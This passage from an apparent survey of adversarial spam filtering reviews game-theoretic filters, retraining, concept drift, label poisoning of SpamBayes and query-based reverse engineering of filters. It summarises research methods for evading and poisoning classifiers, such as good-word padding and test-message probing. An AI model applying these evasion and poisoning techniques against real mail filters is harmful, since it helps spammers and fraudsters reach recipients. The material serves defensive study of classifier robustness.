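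A logistic loss for the senders largely avoids this. Under that loss, a sender whose message already has a low score gains almost nothing by lowering it further, so most legitimate mail stays unchanged in the model. At one typical setting, senders added about 10 words to the average spam message and deleted about 12, but changed less than one word in the average legitimate message.

### Moving at the same time

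Spammers cannot see a provider's weights, so one could also model each side as choosing without seeing the other's choice. The natural solution is then a Nash equilibrium, which Dalvi and colleagues had set aside as too hard to find. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, list the conditions that must hold for playing an equilibrium to be rational. Both sides must know both cost functions, both must minimize their own costs, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are two, the provider may prepare for one while the spammers play the other, and both sides can end up with arbitrarily high costs.

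Whether there is only one turned out to be a delicate question. A theorem from 2009 claimed to answer it, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The replacement requires smooth, convex losses with the same curvature for both players, and enough regularization between them. For logistic regression with every message weighted equally, the regularization condition reduces to

ρ_f × ρ_s ≥ 1

If senders can alter mail easily, ρ_s is small and the filter needs a heavier penalty on large weights (a larger ρ_f) to meet the condition. With ρ_s = 8, for instance, ρ_f must be at least 1/8. The researchers restarted their algorithms from random points and always reached the same equilibrium when the condition held or was violated by a factor of up to 4. With larger violations, some runs did not converge or converged to a different point.

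The condition guarantees that a unique equilibrium exists, but not that spammers will play it. Brückner and Scheffer warn that a spammer who can send test messages to the filter breaks the assumption of simultaneous moves, and that the filter's owner may then be unwise to rely on the equilibrium. The Stackelberg model avoids that problem by assuming a fully informed spammer, which is pessimistic.

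*Classifier Evaluation and Attribute Selection against Active Adversaries* (Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, 2011) reverses the order and lets the spammer move first, according to Brückner and Scheffer. The filter's problem is then easy, since its owner can train on the altered mail. Brückner and Scheffer find this order unnatural because spammers don't reveal future spam in advance. But it resembles the position of an owner who waits for new spam to arrive and then retrains.

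### How the game models did on later mail

The 2011 and 2012 papers tested their filters on the same four collections. One came from an email provider and contained 169,612 messages from 2007 to 2010. The others were mailing-list messages combined with spam from 1999 to 2006, the researchers' own mail from 2005 to 2010, and the public TREC 2007 collection, which covers only about three months. The researchers trained each filter on samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested it on the later mail, split into 20 consecutive periods.

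They scored each filter by its F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the share of spam that the filter blocks). Four collections with 20 periods each give 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table counts only statistically significant differences, with wins first.

| Filter | Against plain SVM | Against logistic regression | Tested by |
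|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case deletion of words | 20–30 | 29–19 | Brückner and colleagues |
| Nash logistic regression | 57–8 | 59–5 | Brückner and colleagues |
| Nash SVM | 65–2 | 71–2 | Brückner and colleagues |
| Worst-case scaling of features | 64–2 | 41–3 | Brückner and Scheffer |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | Brückner and Scheffer |
| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54–6 | 48–6 | Brückner and Scheffer |
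| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69–6 | 57–5 | Brückner and Scheffer |

The game models clearly beat the ordinary filters. Who moves first seems to matter much less, since the logistic Stackelberg filter beat Nash logistic regression in 16 periods and lost in 14.

I would not compare rows from different papers too closely. On the same mail, the plain SVM lost to logistic regression 6–44 in the 2011 paper but beat it 40–2 in the 2012 paper. The papers used different procedures for setting the filters' parameters, which may explain the reversal.

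It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from modeling spammers. On TREC 2007, where the mail had little time to change, the game models gained almost nothing. This is consistent with the models helping when mail changes, but mail changes for many reasons, and nobody in these collections was responding to the filters being tested. The advantage also shrank as the researchers trained on more mail, up to 3,200 messages, so part of it may be protection against overfitting a small sample. The equilibrium filters took up to 150 times as long to train as their ordinary counterparts.

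A more controlled experiment in the 2012 paper shows what the protection costs. The researchers tested logistic regression and its Nash version on untouched mail and on mail altered according to the equilibrium:

| Collection | Untouched: ordinary | Untouched: Nash | Altered: ordinary | Altered: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
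| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter loses 0.033 if nobody attacks and gains 0.013 if the spammers do exactly what the model predicts, so it is a poor choice unless such attacks are the norm. On the mailing lists, it is a good choice because the loss is only 0.003 and the gain is 0.018.

Neither paper reports false positives separately, and an F-measure can rise while the filter blocks more legitimate messages, as long as it catches enough extra spam. Both papers also weighted all messages equally in training, because there was no information about how serious an error on each one would be. The models can give more weight to errors on legitimate mail, so these are gaps in the tests more than in the method.

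### Retraining on simulated attacks

Solving a game requires a new learning algorithm for each combination of filter and spammer. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, proposed a loop, which they call RAD, that works with any learning algorithm:

1. Train the filter on the sorted mail.
2. For each original spam message, compute the spammer's best response to the current filter.
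3. Add every altered message that is not already in the training pile, labelled as spam.
4. Train again, and repeat until the second step produces nothing new.

The loop must end if the number of possible messages is finite, and in the experiments it took 5 to 20 rounds. The researchers found the responses with a simple search that picks a feature at random, makes whichever change to it helps the spammer most, and moves on to another. The search can stop at a disguise that is good but not the best, so they restart it from several random points. If the result is still blocked, the simulated spammer sends the original message.

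The loop comes with a guarantee. When it stops, the pile contains the legitimate mail, the best response for every spam message, and some other spam that can only add to the loss. Therefore

final training loss ≥ this filter's loss under attack ≥ the lowest loss any filter could have under attack

A low final training loss therefore means that the simulated spammer can't do much damage to this filter, at least on the training mail. We can't tell from the guarantee how far the filter is from the best possible one. The guarantee also depends on the simulated responses matching the real ones, so the first inequality may fail if an actual spammer finds better disguises than the search does. Li and colleagues extend the result to searches that sometimes miss the best response, but the bound is then looser and holds only with a certain probability.

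The running example shows what the loop fixes and what it can break. Suppose all the training spam consists of adverts like the one that scores +6. The simulated spammer adds the three strongest good words to each, and the loop adds these copies to the training data alongside the originals. The three words now occur in about half of all spam instead of 1%. Retraining naive Bayes changes their weights from −3, −2 and −2 to about +1.6, +2.6 and +2.6. The bare advert now scores +4.6. Adding the three remaining good words lowers its score only to +1.6, so no disguise works and the loop stops.

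Unlike the 2004 filter, this one blocks the bare advert, because the originals stay in the pile. It also blocks the advert with all six good words, which now scores about +8.4. But it also adds 3.2 to the score of a legitimate message that contains the strongest good word and neither of the next two, and 17% of legitimate mail contains that strongest word. Of this increase, 0.7 arises because the copies double the amount of spam in the pile, which raises every score. An owner might want to restore the balance by giving the copies less weight, but Li and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

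They tested the loop on email from the Enron collection. With 30 binary features, each recording whether a word is present, it did nearly as well as an earlier algorithm that directly minimizes the loss under attack. That algorithm can't handle many more features. With 2,000 binary features, the loop made naive Bayes, logistic regression, an SVM and a three-layer neural network all much harder to evade. The neural network was still the easiest of the four to evade, but when the features were word frequencies, it was the hardest, even without the loop.

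Li and colleagues report that retraining never made a filter significantly worse on untouched data and sometimes improved it. But the main comparison behind that claim uses images of handwritten digits, where a false positive is no worse than any other misread digit. On the Enron mail, the retrained filters kept high precision under attack, so they can't have blocked much legitimate mail. High precision doesn't establish whether they blocked one legitimate message in a thousand or one in ten thousand, however, and that difference is important for a filter that deletes mail.

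For their most interesting test, Li and colleagues drew on an earlier experiment in which volunteers tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past an SVM. Researchers had built a statistical model of how the volunteers went about it. Li and colleagues used this model as the simulated spammer in their loop, then tested the filter on what the volunteers had written. The retrained filter caught considerably more of it than the ordinary SVM. The volunteers were also much less effective than the automated attacks, which suggests that tests with automated attacks overstate the danger in many settings. The test was very small, based on only ten emails, and the volunteers were not professional spammers.

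### Is anticipating better than reacting?

The argument for all these methods is that a filter already trained on an attack blocks it from the first message, whereas an owner who waits for the attack lets messages through until somebody notices and labels them. Training in advance works if the owner can predict roughly what spammers will do, if preparing for it does little harm when they do something milder, and if their next attack involves features the filter already uses.

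In the experiments on later mail, every filter learned from the oldest messages and then stayed the same, in some cases for years. The experiments show that an owner who trains a filter only once should probably prepare for an opponent, but they don't compare anticipating an opponent with reacting to one. A real provider would retrain, and Brückner and colleagues say that repeated games would describe that situation better.

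Predicting the spammer's behavior requires guessing a cost model. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_s from data by training on the oldest 2,000 messages and testing on the next 2,000. The value of ρ_s made almost no difference on those test messages, although it mattered on later mail. They concluded that ρ_s is difficult to estimate without labelled future mail or some other knowledge of the senders, and fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM.

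Li and colleagues have some evidence that a filter can still work when its designers guess wrong about the spammer. Their filter held up when they trained it for a spammer whose penalty for changing a message grows exponentially with the size of the change, then attacked it with one whose penalty grows quadratically. This is a fairly small error, however, because both spammers want to stay close to the original message and differ only in how quickly the penalty grows.

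Adversarial risk analysis, the approach behind ACRA, replaces the single guess about the spammer with probabilities for the spammer's possible goals, costs and beliefs. These probabilities are still guesses, but allowing for doubt can change the filter's decision. Suppose the owner in the running example is 90% sure that the spammer disguises adverts as predicted, but allows a 10% chance that the spammer alters nothing. The bare advert at +6 had odds of spam of about 403 under plain naive Bayes. The filter by Dalvi and colleagues reduces them to zero and passes the advert. With the 10% chance included, the odds are still about 40, and the filter blocks it. The 10% chance doesn't help with the version that contains the −3 word and one −2 word. That version scores +1, so its odds fall from 2.7 to 0.27 and it gets through.

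Excessive pessimism is a real problem, as Zhou and colleagues found, but not a reason to ignore the opponent. Brückner and Scheffer trained one of their Stackelberg filters against a spammer who wanted only to hurt it. That filter lost by 9 periods to 48 to the logistic version, whose spammer had the more plausible goal of getting low scores, but it beat the plain SVM, which was trained without a model of the spammer, by 50 to 8.

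New features are harder to defend against. A simulated spammer can only make changes its programmer has described, and a filter that counts words has no weight for a spelling it has never seen. Training against worst-case deletion prepares the filter to lose the old spelling, but only for up to K words. Similar tricks work against newer filters. Hotoğlu and colleagues cite DeepWordBug, an algorithm that makes small changes to individual characters and reduced accuracy on Enron spam from 99% to 40%. An owner who knows about it can add such misspellings to the retraining loop. Adverts hidden in images would need another simulation, as would any other new trick. Adversarial risk analysis doesn't solve this problem, because the owner can't assign a probability to a trick nobody has thought of.

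## Retraining on new mail

A filter can learn a new trick from the first messages that use it, even if nobody anticipated the trick. Lowd and Meek considered several defenses against spammers who add good words to their messages, and found that only frequent retraining worked. Retraining requires no game theory or model of the spammer's costs. However, some spam of every new kind gets through first, and someone has to label it for the filter.

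### Why spam keeps changing

A filter trained in January can misclassify mail in June because spam, legitimate mail, or the proportion of the two has changed. Each of these changes counts as concept drift.

The proportion of spam alone can vary widely. Fawcett reports that Kristian Eide, who was testing filters on his own mail, received between 32% and 90% spam on different days of one month. In the naive Bayes formula, going from the lower proportion to the higher one changes every message's score by about 3, as much as the strongest good word does in the running example.

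Spam topics also change. In April 2003, a wave of spam advertised decks of playing cards that showed "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon faded, and few of its distinctive words remained useful for spotting spam. Fawcett also tracked individual words through the spam of 2002. "Free" and "click" came and went all year, "christmas" peaked near the end, and the vocabulary of a Nigerian money scam appeared in one burst in week 18.

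Ordinary drift would happen even if nobody filtered mail. Fawcett distinguishes it from the arms race, in which spammers change their messages because of the filters. Spellings like "v.ia.g.ra" exist only because filters learned the normal spelling. Dalvi and colleagues complained that algorithms for concept drift ignored the way spammers respond to filters.

The reason spam changed affects what happens after the filter is updated. When spammers start advertising a new product, such as playing cards, learning its vocabulary is enough until another product appears. But if a spammer writes "v.ia.g.ra" to evade the filter, learning that spelling gives the spammer a reason to try "vi@gra", so the update itself prompts the next change. Tests on archived mail mostly miss this effect because researchers replay old messages in date order, and the senders were reacting to the filters of the time,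 never to the one under test.

### Updating after every message

Online learning means updating a filter after each labelled message or small batch, instead of training it again from scratch. Goodman and Yih (2006), in *Online Discriminative Spam Filter Training*, describe a very simple version for logistic regression. Every weight starts at zero. When a message arrives, the filter adds up the weights of its words and turns the score into a probability of spam:

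p = e^score / (1 + e^score)

When the correct label arrives, the filter adjusts the weight of every word in that message:

if spam: new weight = old weight + r(1 − p)

if legitimate: new weight = old weight − r p

Here r is the learning rate, usually 0.02. Each weight changes by nearly 0.02 after a confident mistake and by almost nothing after a confident, correct verdict.

Suppose the advert from the running example gets through with a score of −1, contains 100 different words, and a recipient reports it. The filter had put the probability of spam at 0.27, so each word's weight rises by 0.02 × 0.73, or about 0.015. This raises the score of the next identical copy by 1.46, to +0.46, so one report is enough to block it. The same report would block another advert that had scored −1 only if it shared at least 69 of the 100 words. If it shared only the three good words, its score would rise by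 0.04.

Goodman and Yih tested the method on mail from the 2005 spam competition of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where filters received the correct label after each message. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of legitimate mail, their filter missed 1.72% of the spam in the Enron collection, against 1.78% for the next best entry. But they had tuned it on that collection. On a private mailbox they never saw, it missed 6.6%, against 3.56% for the best entry. The method was therefore competitive but not clearly better than its rivals. Its unoptimized code could process about 30 messages a second.

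Support vector machines are harder to keep current, because each update means solving an optimization problem over the stored messages. In *Relaxed Online SVMs for Spam Filtering*, Sculley and Wachman (2007) first re-solved the full problem whenever the filter got a message wrong or nearly wrong. This took 242,160 seconds for 92,189 messages, or 2.6 seconds per message. They then used only the latest 10,000 messages, made one pass over them per update, and tolerated slightly more near misses. These changes cut the time to 24,720 seconds, and the chance that the filter would rank a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random spam message rose only from 0.0084% to 0.0090%.

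A filter also has to learn features it has never seen, such as a new misspelling. Goodman and Yih kept every word, even those that occurred once, so a new spelling gets a weight from the first labelled message that contains it. Filters that use a fixed selection of features have to choose them again. *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, 2005) describes a filter that compares new messages with stored examples, and reports that combining new examples with periodic reselection of features was effective in tracking drift. The version tested a year later added the messages it had misclassified to its examples every day and reselected features every month.

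### How much to remember

In the running example, suppose the owner retrains the filter on adverts disguised with the three strongest good words until those words have no weight. An advert with the old disguise now scores +6. The other three good words together lower the score by only 3, so even an advert with all six scores +3, and the filter blocks it.

Naive Bayes doesn't need to go that far. Once disguised adverts make up about 0.4% of the training spam, each of the three words has lost a third of a point, so the old disguise stops working. The spammer then needs a fourth word, which wipes out the whole profit. At about 3%, even all six words together are too weak to disguise an advert.

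In a collection with 250,000 spams, however, 0.4% is still 1,000 messages. The owner can reach that share sooner by giving new messages extra weight or discarding old ones, but the filter then forgets old spam faster as well as learning new spam faster. If the adverts that used a disguise have dropped out of the training mail, the spammer can use the disguise again, as the simulated spammer did in the repeated game by Dalvi and colleagues.

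Keeping all the old spam doesn't solve the problem either. If 1,500 of 250,000 saved spam messages are disguised adverts, their share is 0.6% and the disguise fails. If other spam then doubles the total to 500,000, their share falls to 0.3% and the disguise works again.

Sculley and Wachman's filter partly avoids this problem. It retrains on recent messages but starts from the old weights, so a feature that appears in none of those messages keeps its weight. A strange spelling from last year can therefore still count against a message. Keeping old weights doesn't help much against good words, because legitimate mail keeps using them and the filter can learn to trust them again. In their tests, a memory of 500 to 10,000 messages did almost as well as the whole history, and only memories shorter than 100 messages did clearly worse.

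Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006), in *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques*, tested an ensemble of at most ten classifiers, adding one trained on each new block of mail and dropping the oldest. It did no better than the single filter that stored the messages it misclassified, in tests on two people's mail (10,000 messages each over a year). The best ensemble dropped classifiers that had done badly on recent mail, regardless of age.

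### How fast old mail goes stale

In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" is legitimate mail), Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how well a spam filter works if nobody retrains it. They used 160,000 messages that one person received over eight months and about 207,000 that another received over eleven. They trained a filter of Goodman and Yih's type on one month of mail and tested it on the most recent month, then repeated this with older and older training months.

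For the first person, the chance of ranking a legitimate message above a spam rose from 0.02% with fresh training mail to between 0.1% and 0.2% with mail six or seven months old. For the second, it rose from about 0.015% to 0.025%, but the margins of error were wide enough that there may have been no change. The researchers concluded that the common belief that filters should train only on recent mail isn't always right.

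In one experiment, a filter trained on new spam and old legitimate mail did worse than one trained on old mail of both kinds. It blocked nearly all spam but also misclassified far more legitimate mail, because it had learned to tell new messages from old ones. Mail headers contain many clues to when a message was sent, including daylight saving time settings, the server's software version, and ID numbers derived from the clock. If all the new examples are spam, the filter learns to treat each of these clues as a sign of spam.

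Deleting the explicit dates made no measurable difference, and deleting the headers entirely increased the error tenfold. The problem was solved by training the same filter to tell new mail from old and removing the features it relied on. The first person's filter then did nearly as well with old spam and new legitimate mail as with new mail of both kinds.

The study covers only two people and one type of classifier. It also measures the combined effect of ordinary drift and spammers' general efforts to evade filters. A spammer targeting this particular filter could presumably have degraded it much faster, since Lowd and Meek's simulated attacks defeated the filters they tested without any time passing.

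### The race between update and campaign

Reaction time is the time from the first delivered message of a new attack to the moment the updated filter blocks it. It includes the time people take to notice and report the message, as well as the time for retraining and for getting the new weights to every machine that uses them. If a campaign lasts T hours at an even rate and the reaction time is R, the share that gets through is

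share delivered = R / T, or everything if R is longer than T

If a spam campaign is spread evenly over 24 hours, a filter that takes 6 hours to react lets 25% of the messages through, and one that takes 1 hour lets about 4% through.

Retraining on a fixed schedule can come too late to stop much of a spam campaign. If the filter updates once a day and a day-long campaign starts at a random time, the update comes 12 hours later on average, when half the campaign's messages have already arrived. With weekly retraining, an average of about 93% arrive before the update. These figures assume that the first update is enough to block the remaining messages and that somebody has labelled an example by then.

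The spammer can also send the whole campaign within an hour, so that a filter that takes an hour to react responds too late. Sending that fast requires more machines, however, and may itself look suspicious.

How quickly the filter must react depends on what the disguise costs the spammer. In the running example, the three words cost 3 units per message and a delivery is worth 4. If the spammer pays that cost for blocked messages too, a 24-hour campaign loses money when the filter reacts within 18 hours. If the 3 units mainly reflect a weaker sales pitch, the cost applies only to delivered messages, and each of them still earns 1 unit, however few there are.

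### Does the argument for retraining hold?

A filter owner who relies on retraining alone assumes that attacks repeat, people notice failures quickly, an update also stops variants of the attack, and failures before the update do little harm. Whether each assumption holds can depend on the kind of spam.

Retraining assumes that attacks repeat. Advertising spam does so almost by definition, since bulk mail is profitable only if the spammer sends many similar messages. The age study also supports the assumption, because months-old spam would have been poor training material if spammers had been inventing everything afresh. Martins da Cruz and Cormack also found that a filter using only the headers did nearly as well as one using whole messages, while a filter using only the text did much worse. They suggest that spammers change their wording but keep sending through similar networks of hijacked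 computers. The assumption fails for a fraudulent message written for one recipient, because there is no second copy for the updated filter to block.

Many of the impressive results for online filters assume that people notice failures quickly. In the TREC tests, filters received the correct label immediately after every message, which no real user provides. At a large mail service, one person's report can protect everyone who hasn't received the message yet. A filter on one person's computer gets its first report only after that person has seen the spam, and the report helps only if the spammer writes again. People take longer to notice false positives because they rarely read the spam folder.

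**The update stops variants.** Lowd and Meek ran the most direct test. They took 5,000 recent messages and disguised the spam with good words that a spammer could have found by sending test messages. They added words to each spam message one at a time, from a list of 1,000, until it passed the filter. If 100 words weren't enough, they used the original message. They then added these 5,000 messages to the 500,000 old ones, duplicating the new ones to give them more influence, retrained the filter, and tested it on another 5,000.

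| Filter | Source of words | Change in blocked spam before retraining | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | any good words | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes | strongest good words | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy | any good words | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy | strongest good words | −99.9% | −0.15% |

The changes are relative to the amount of spam each filter blocked when not under attack. Retraining almost completely reversed the attack's effect, and performance on undisguised spam also improved slightly.

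This is good evidence that a filter can generalize from some combinations of words on a list to other combinations. It is weaker evidence that the filter would work against spammers who respond to the retraining, because Lowd and Meek describe no new search for good words against the retrained filter. They also chose the number of duplicates that gave the best results on the test data. They acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

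That hope is justified in the running example because the spammer has only six good words and the three that remain are too weak. A real filter has thousands of good words, so the spammer can find many replacements in legitimate mail. With the online update above, a single report barely affects an advert with different wording. The owner gains most if each new list takes the spammer more effort than the previous one, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

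Retraining is a much better defense against advertising than against fraud, even when both use the same disguise, because some messages get through before the filter is retrained. If 4% of a million messages get through, about 40,000 are delivered. That is tolerable for adverts, which are only a small irritation, but fraud can do more harm. Fawcett notes that people who gave the Nigerian scammers access to a bank account usually found it emptied, and retraining the filter afterwards does not help them.

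### Who provides the labels?

Someone has to read new mail and label it as spam or legitimate before a filter can be retrained on it. Lowd and Meek's half a million labels came from Hotmail users who had volunteered to sort some of their messages. The researchers pooled the labels because each user had contributed too few to train a personal filter.

One way to save labour is to have people label only some of the mail, typically the messages whose scores are close to the threshold. This works well when the messages the filter misclassifies are among them. A spammer who adds a few more good words than necessary moves the advert's score well clear of the threshold, so it is never selected for labelling.

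A filter's owner can also retrain it on whichever kind of label is easiest to collect. The owner can set up unused addresses that receive nothing but spam, or rely on users who report spam in their inbox but never check the spam folder. Martins da Cruz and Cormack simulated this by adding only new spam or only new legitimate mail. The filter made fewer errors on the kind of mail it had received and more on the other kind. An owner who retrains only on reports of missed spam should therefore expect the filter to block more legitimate mail.

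Chinavle, Kolari and colleagues (2009), in *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam*, tried to do without new labels. They worked on spam blogs, which are websites that programs assemble from copied text to raise other sites' search rankings. Their ensemble had five classifiers, one each for a blog's words, its character sequences, its outgoing links, the text of those links, and its formatting tags. A spammer is unlikely to change all of these at once, so a change of tactics should affect only some of the classifiers and cause them to start disagreeing with the others.

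The agreement between classifiers i and j over n blogs is the fraction to which they give the same verdict:

agreement(i, j) = (number of blogs with the same verdict from i and j) / n

Computing the agreement between two classifiers doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. The system checked each pair of classifiers after every 100 blogs. If a pair's agreement had fallen below 95% of its original value, the system retrained one or both classifiers, using the ensemble's combined verdicts as labels.

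The researchers trained it on 1,400 blogs from 2005 and ran it on 1,500 from 2006. For comparison, they repeated each test with labels that people had assigned:

| What the system retrained | Accuracy, own labels | Retrainings | Accuracy, human labels | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| Only the classifier in the most weak pairs | 94.9% | 6.8 | 95.1% | 7 |
| Every classifier in a weak pair | 95.0% | 17.6 | 95.9% | 14.75 |
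| All five, at every check | 95.1% | 65 | 96.4% | 65 |

Retraining one classifier about seven times worked nearly as well as retraining all five at every opportunity, at least when the system had to generate its own labels. Human labels improved the results by as much as another 1.3 points.

Classifiers can agree and both be wrong, as Chinavle and colleagues admit. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on 82% of cases. If one of them drops to 70% accuracy, agreement falls to 66%, which triggers retraining. But if a new trick fools both of them on the same 20% of cases and leaves the rest unchanged, each one's accuracy falls to 72% while agreement rises to about 86%, so the system does not retrain. If it did retrain for some other reason, it would learn from its own verdicts that the new spam was legitimate.

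The researchers expected that using more classifiers, with different features, would make a shared failure less likely. Their test couldn't show whether they were right, because no spammer was trying to fool the whole ensemble. They also shuffled the 2006 blogs, so the system faced one sudden change and no gradual drift. Half the blogs were spam, and the results don't separate false positives from missed spam, so it's hard to say whether the method would be safe for email. Delany and colleagues rejected a related idea, adding training data when the measured error rises, because a mail filter shouldn't have to perform badly before it gets updated.

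### False labels and planted mail

Frequent updates also give wrong labels more chances to damage the filter. Lowd and Meek mention that users may mislabel mail by accident or out of malice, or disagree about what counts as spam. A false label has an especially large effect in Goodman and Yih's method because the update is largest when the label contradicts the filter. Suppose a newsletter contains 200 different words and scores −3, and a subscriber reports it as spam instead of unsubscribing. The update raises each word's weight by about 0.019 and the total score by 3.8. If the next issue uses the same words, it scores +0.8 and the filter blocks it.

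Lowering the learning rate or requiring several people to report a message would prevent this, but either would slow the filter's reaction. Martins da Cruz and Cormack also cite Sculley's doctoral thesis, which found that some filters fail easily when labels are noisy if they train repeatedly until they make no errors.

An attacker can do harm even if every label is correct. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made SpamBayes unusable by sending it messages that each contained up to 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups. Such messages really are spam, so a user who labels them correctly teaches the filter to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. The attacker wants people to switch the filter off. Padding adverts with good words can have a milder version of this effect, as retraining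 on simulated attacks already showed.

Nelson and colleagues proposed testing each message before the filter learns from it, a method called Reject On Negative Impact. The filter's owner draws a training set of 20 messages and a test set of 50, trains the filter with and without the candidate message, and compares the number of errors. The owner repeats this for five draws and discards the candidate if it does significant harm on average. Each word-list attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while none of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those two values rejected every attack message and no ordinary spam.

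The trial was small, and the attack messages were about as conspicuous as possible. An attacker could try spreading the words over many shorter messages, each with an effect below the cut-off. The defense may also reject a heavily padded advert as too harmful to train on, and then the filter never learns to block it.

Another defense keeps the planted messages in the training data but moves the filter's thresholds. When an attack raises all scores, most spam still scores higher than most legitimate mail, so the owner can train on half the messages and use the other half to set new thresholds. SpamBayes has two thresholds, with an "unsure" category between them. The method stopped the filter from labelling any legitimate mail as spam, but when attack messages were only 1% of the total, it also put almost all spam into the unsure category, which users would have had to sort themselves.

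Neither defense works well against an attacker who wants to block one particular message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a company sending spam to its customer that contains a competitor's name, products and staff, so that the filter will later block the competitor's bid. With 300 such messages added to a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified it 60% of the time. Testing each planted message for harm doesn't help, because the harm is to an email that hasn't arrived yet.

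Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier proposal that might make it harder for spammers to guess which words help a message pass the filter. The filter would count a word as a sign of legitimate mail only if outsiders were unlikely to know that the recipient uses it, and would treat common words as neutral. A competitor's name would presumably be easy to guess, but a colleague's nickname or the title of an internal project might not be.

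## Secret filters and probing by test messages

A filter that treats a colleague's nickname as a sign of legitimate mail works only as long as spammers don't know the nickname. Ordinary filters also benefit from spammers' ignorance. In the running example, adding good words isn't worthwhile for a spammer who has to guess the words' weights.

The spammer can get the missing information by probing, which means sending test messages to an account behind the filter and seeing which ones arrive. How well secrecy protects a filter depends largely on how many test messages the spammer needs.

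### What an owner can hide

A filter's owner can try to hide the training mail, the features, the weights, the threshold or the verdicts. Hiding the features keeps spammers from knowing what to change, and hiding the weights keeps them from knowing which changes help most. The training mail matters because anyone who has it and knows the learning algorithm can train a copy of the filter and look up the weights. Barreno adds that a filter can itself be sensitive. If a hospital's spam filter has learned from the staff's email, its internal state may contain medical information.

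Hiding only the threshold achieves little. Suppose the spammer in the example knows all six weights but not whether the threshold is 0 or −2, and so doesn't know whether the advert needs three good words or four. The spammer can find out by sending one test message with the three strongest words and checking whether it gets through.

A secret filter also classifies the same message the same way every time until its owner retrains it, so a spammer can combine the results of many test messages. Randomized filters are meant to prevent this by changing part of the filtering rule at random.

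### Finding a cheap disguise from verdicts alone

Lowd and Meek worked out how much a spammer can achieve using only a filter's yes-or-no verdicts. In their framework, "adversarial classifier reverse engineering", the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, knows the features and the cost of changing each one, and can get the verdict on any other message. The spammer seeks a message that passes and costs at most k times as much as the lowest-cost message that would pass. A filter is "k-learnable" if some method always finds such a message with a number of queries that grows no faster than a power of the number of features.

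Some filters are not learnable in this sense. For example, a filter might pass only two messages, one of which the spammer already has but can't use as an advert. The spammer can find the other only by guessing among 2^n possibilities, where n is the number of yes-or-no features. This filter would also block almost all legitimate mail. At the other extreme, a handwritten rule might block any message that contains certain phrases and lacks certain others. The spammer can start from a blocked message and change one feature at a time. If changing a feature gets the message through, that feature is part of the rule, so n queries reveal the whole rule.

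Linear filters are also learnable. If the features can take any value, the spammer can get as close to the lowest possible cost as desired. The spammer first changes the blocked message into the passed one, one feature at a time. The verdict must flip at some point, which takes at most n queries and leads to a message very close to the boundary. From there, the spammer measures how far each of the other features has to move to flip the verdict again. Features with large weights need only small moves, so these distances reveal the relative weights. The lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost. If the filter in the example counted repeated words, the spammer could write the −3 word twice, at a cost of 2 units instead of 3.

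Filters that only record whether a word is present are harder to reverse engineer. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect a verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A word with a tiny weight matters only when the other words bring the score within that amount of the threshold, and finding such a combination is like finding numbers that add up to an exact total.

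The spammer does not need to know how the filter works. If all changes count equally, the spammer can efficiently find a disguise with at most twice as many changes as necessary. The spammer starts with a version that passes the filter, then repeatedly tries to undo one change or replace two changes with a single new one, keeping any version that still passes.

In the example, the advert with all six good words scores −4 and passes. If the spammer first removes the −3 word, the score rises to −1. Removing a −2 word would now get the message blocked, but the spammer can remove one of the −1 words, which leaves four words and a score of exactly zero. The spammer can't remove any other word, but can replace the two remaining −1 words with the −3 word. That leaves three words, the fewest that will get the message through.

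The factor of two comes from a short argument. Suppose the score has to fall by R and the cheapest disguise has m words, so that its strongest word lowers the score by at least R/m. Suppose also that the spammer's current disguise has more than 2m words and needs every one of them. If we leave out any one word, the rest lower the score by less than R in total. They form at least m pairs, so at least one pair lowers the score by less than R/m, and the spammer can replace that pair with the strong word. The search therefore never gets stuck on a disguise with more than twice as many words as necessary. (The full proof also deals with words that appear in both disguises.)

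### How many test messages it took

Lowd and Meek tried an optimized version of this search on the naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters they had trained on Hotmail messages. The filters had almost 290,000 features. The simulated spammer used one of three much smaller lists, containing either 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the search 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, starting each run with one spam and one legitimate email.

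| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost above the minimum | Median test messages | Most test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Dictionary | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Common | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | Random | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Dictionary | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | Common | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
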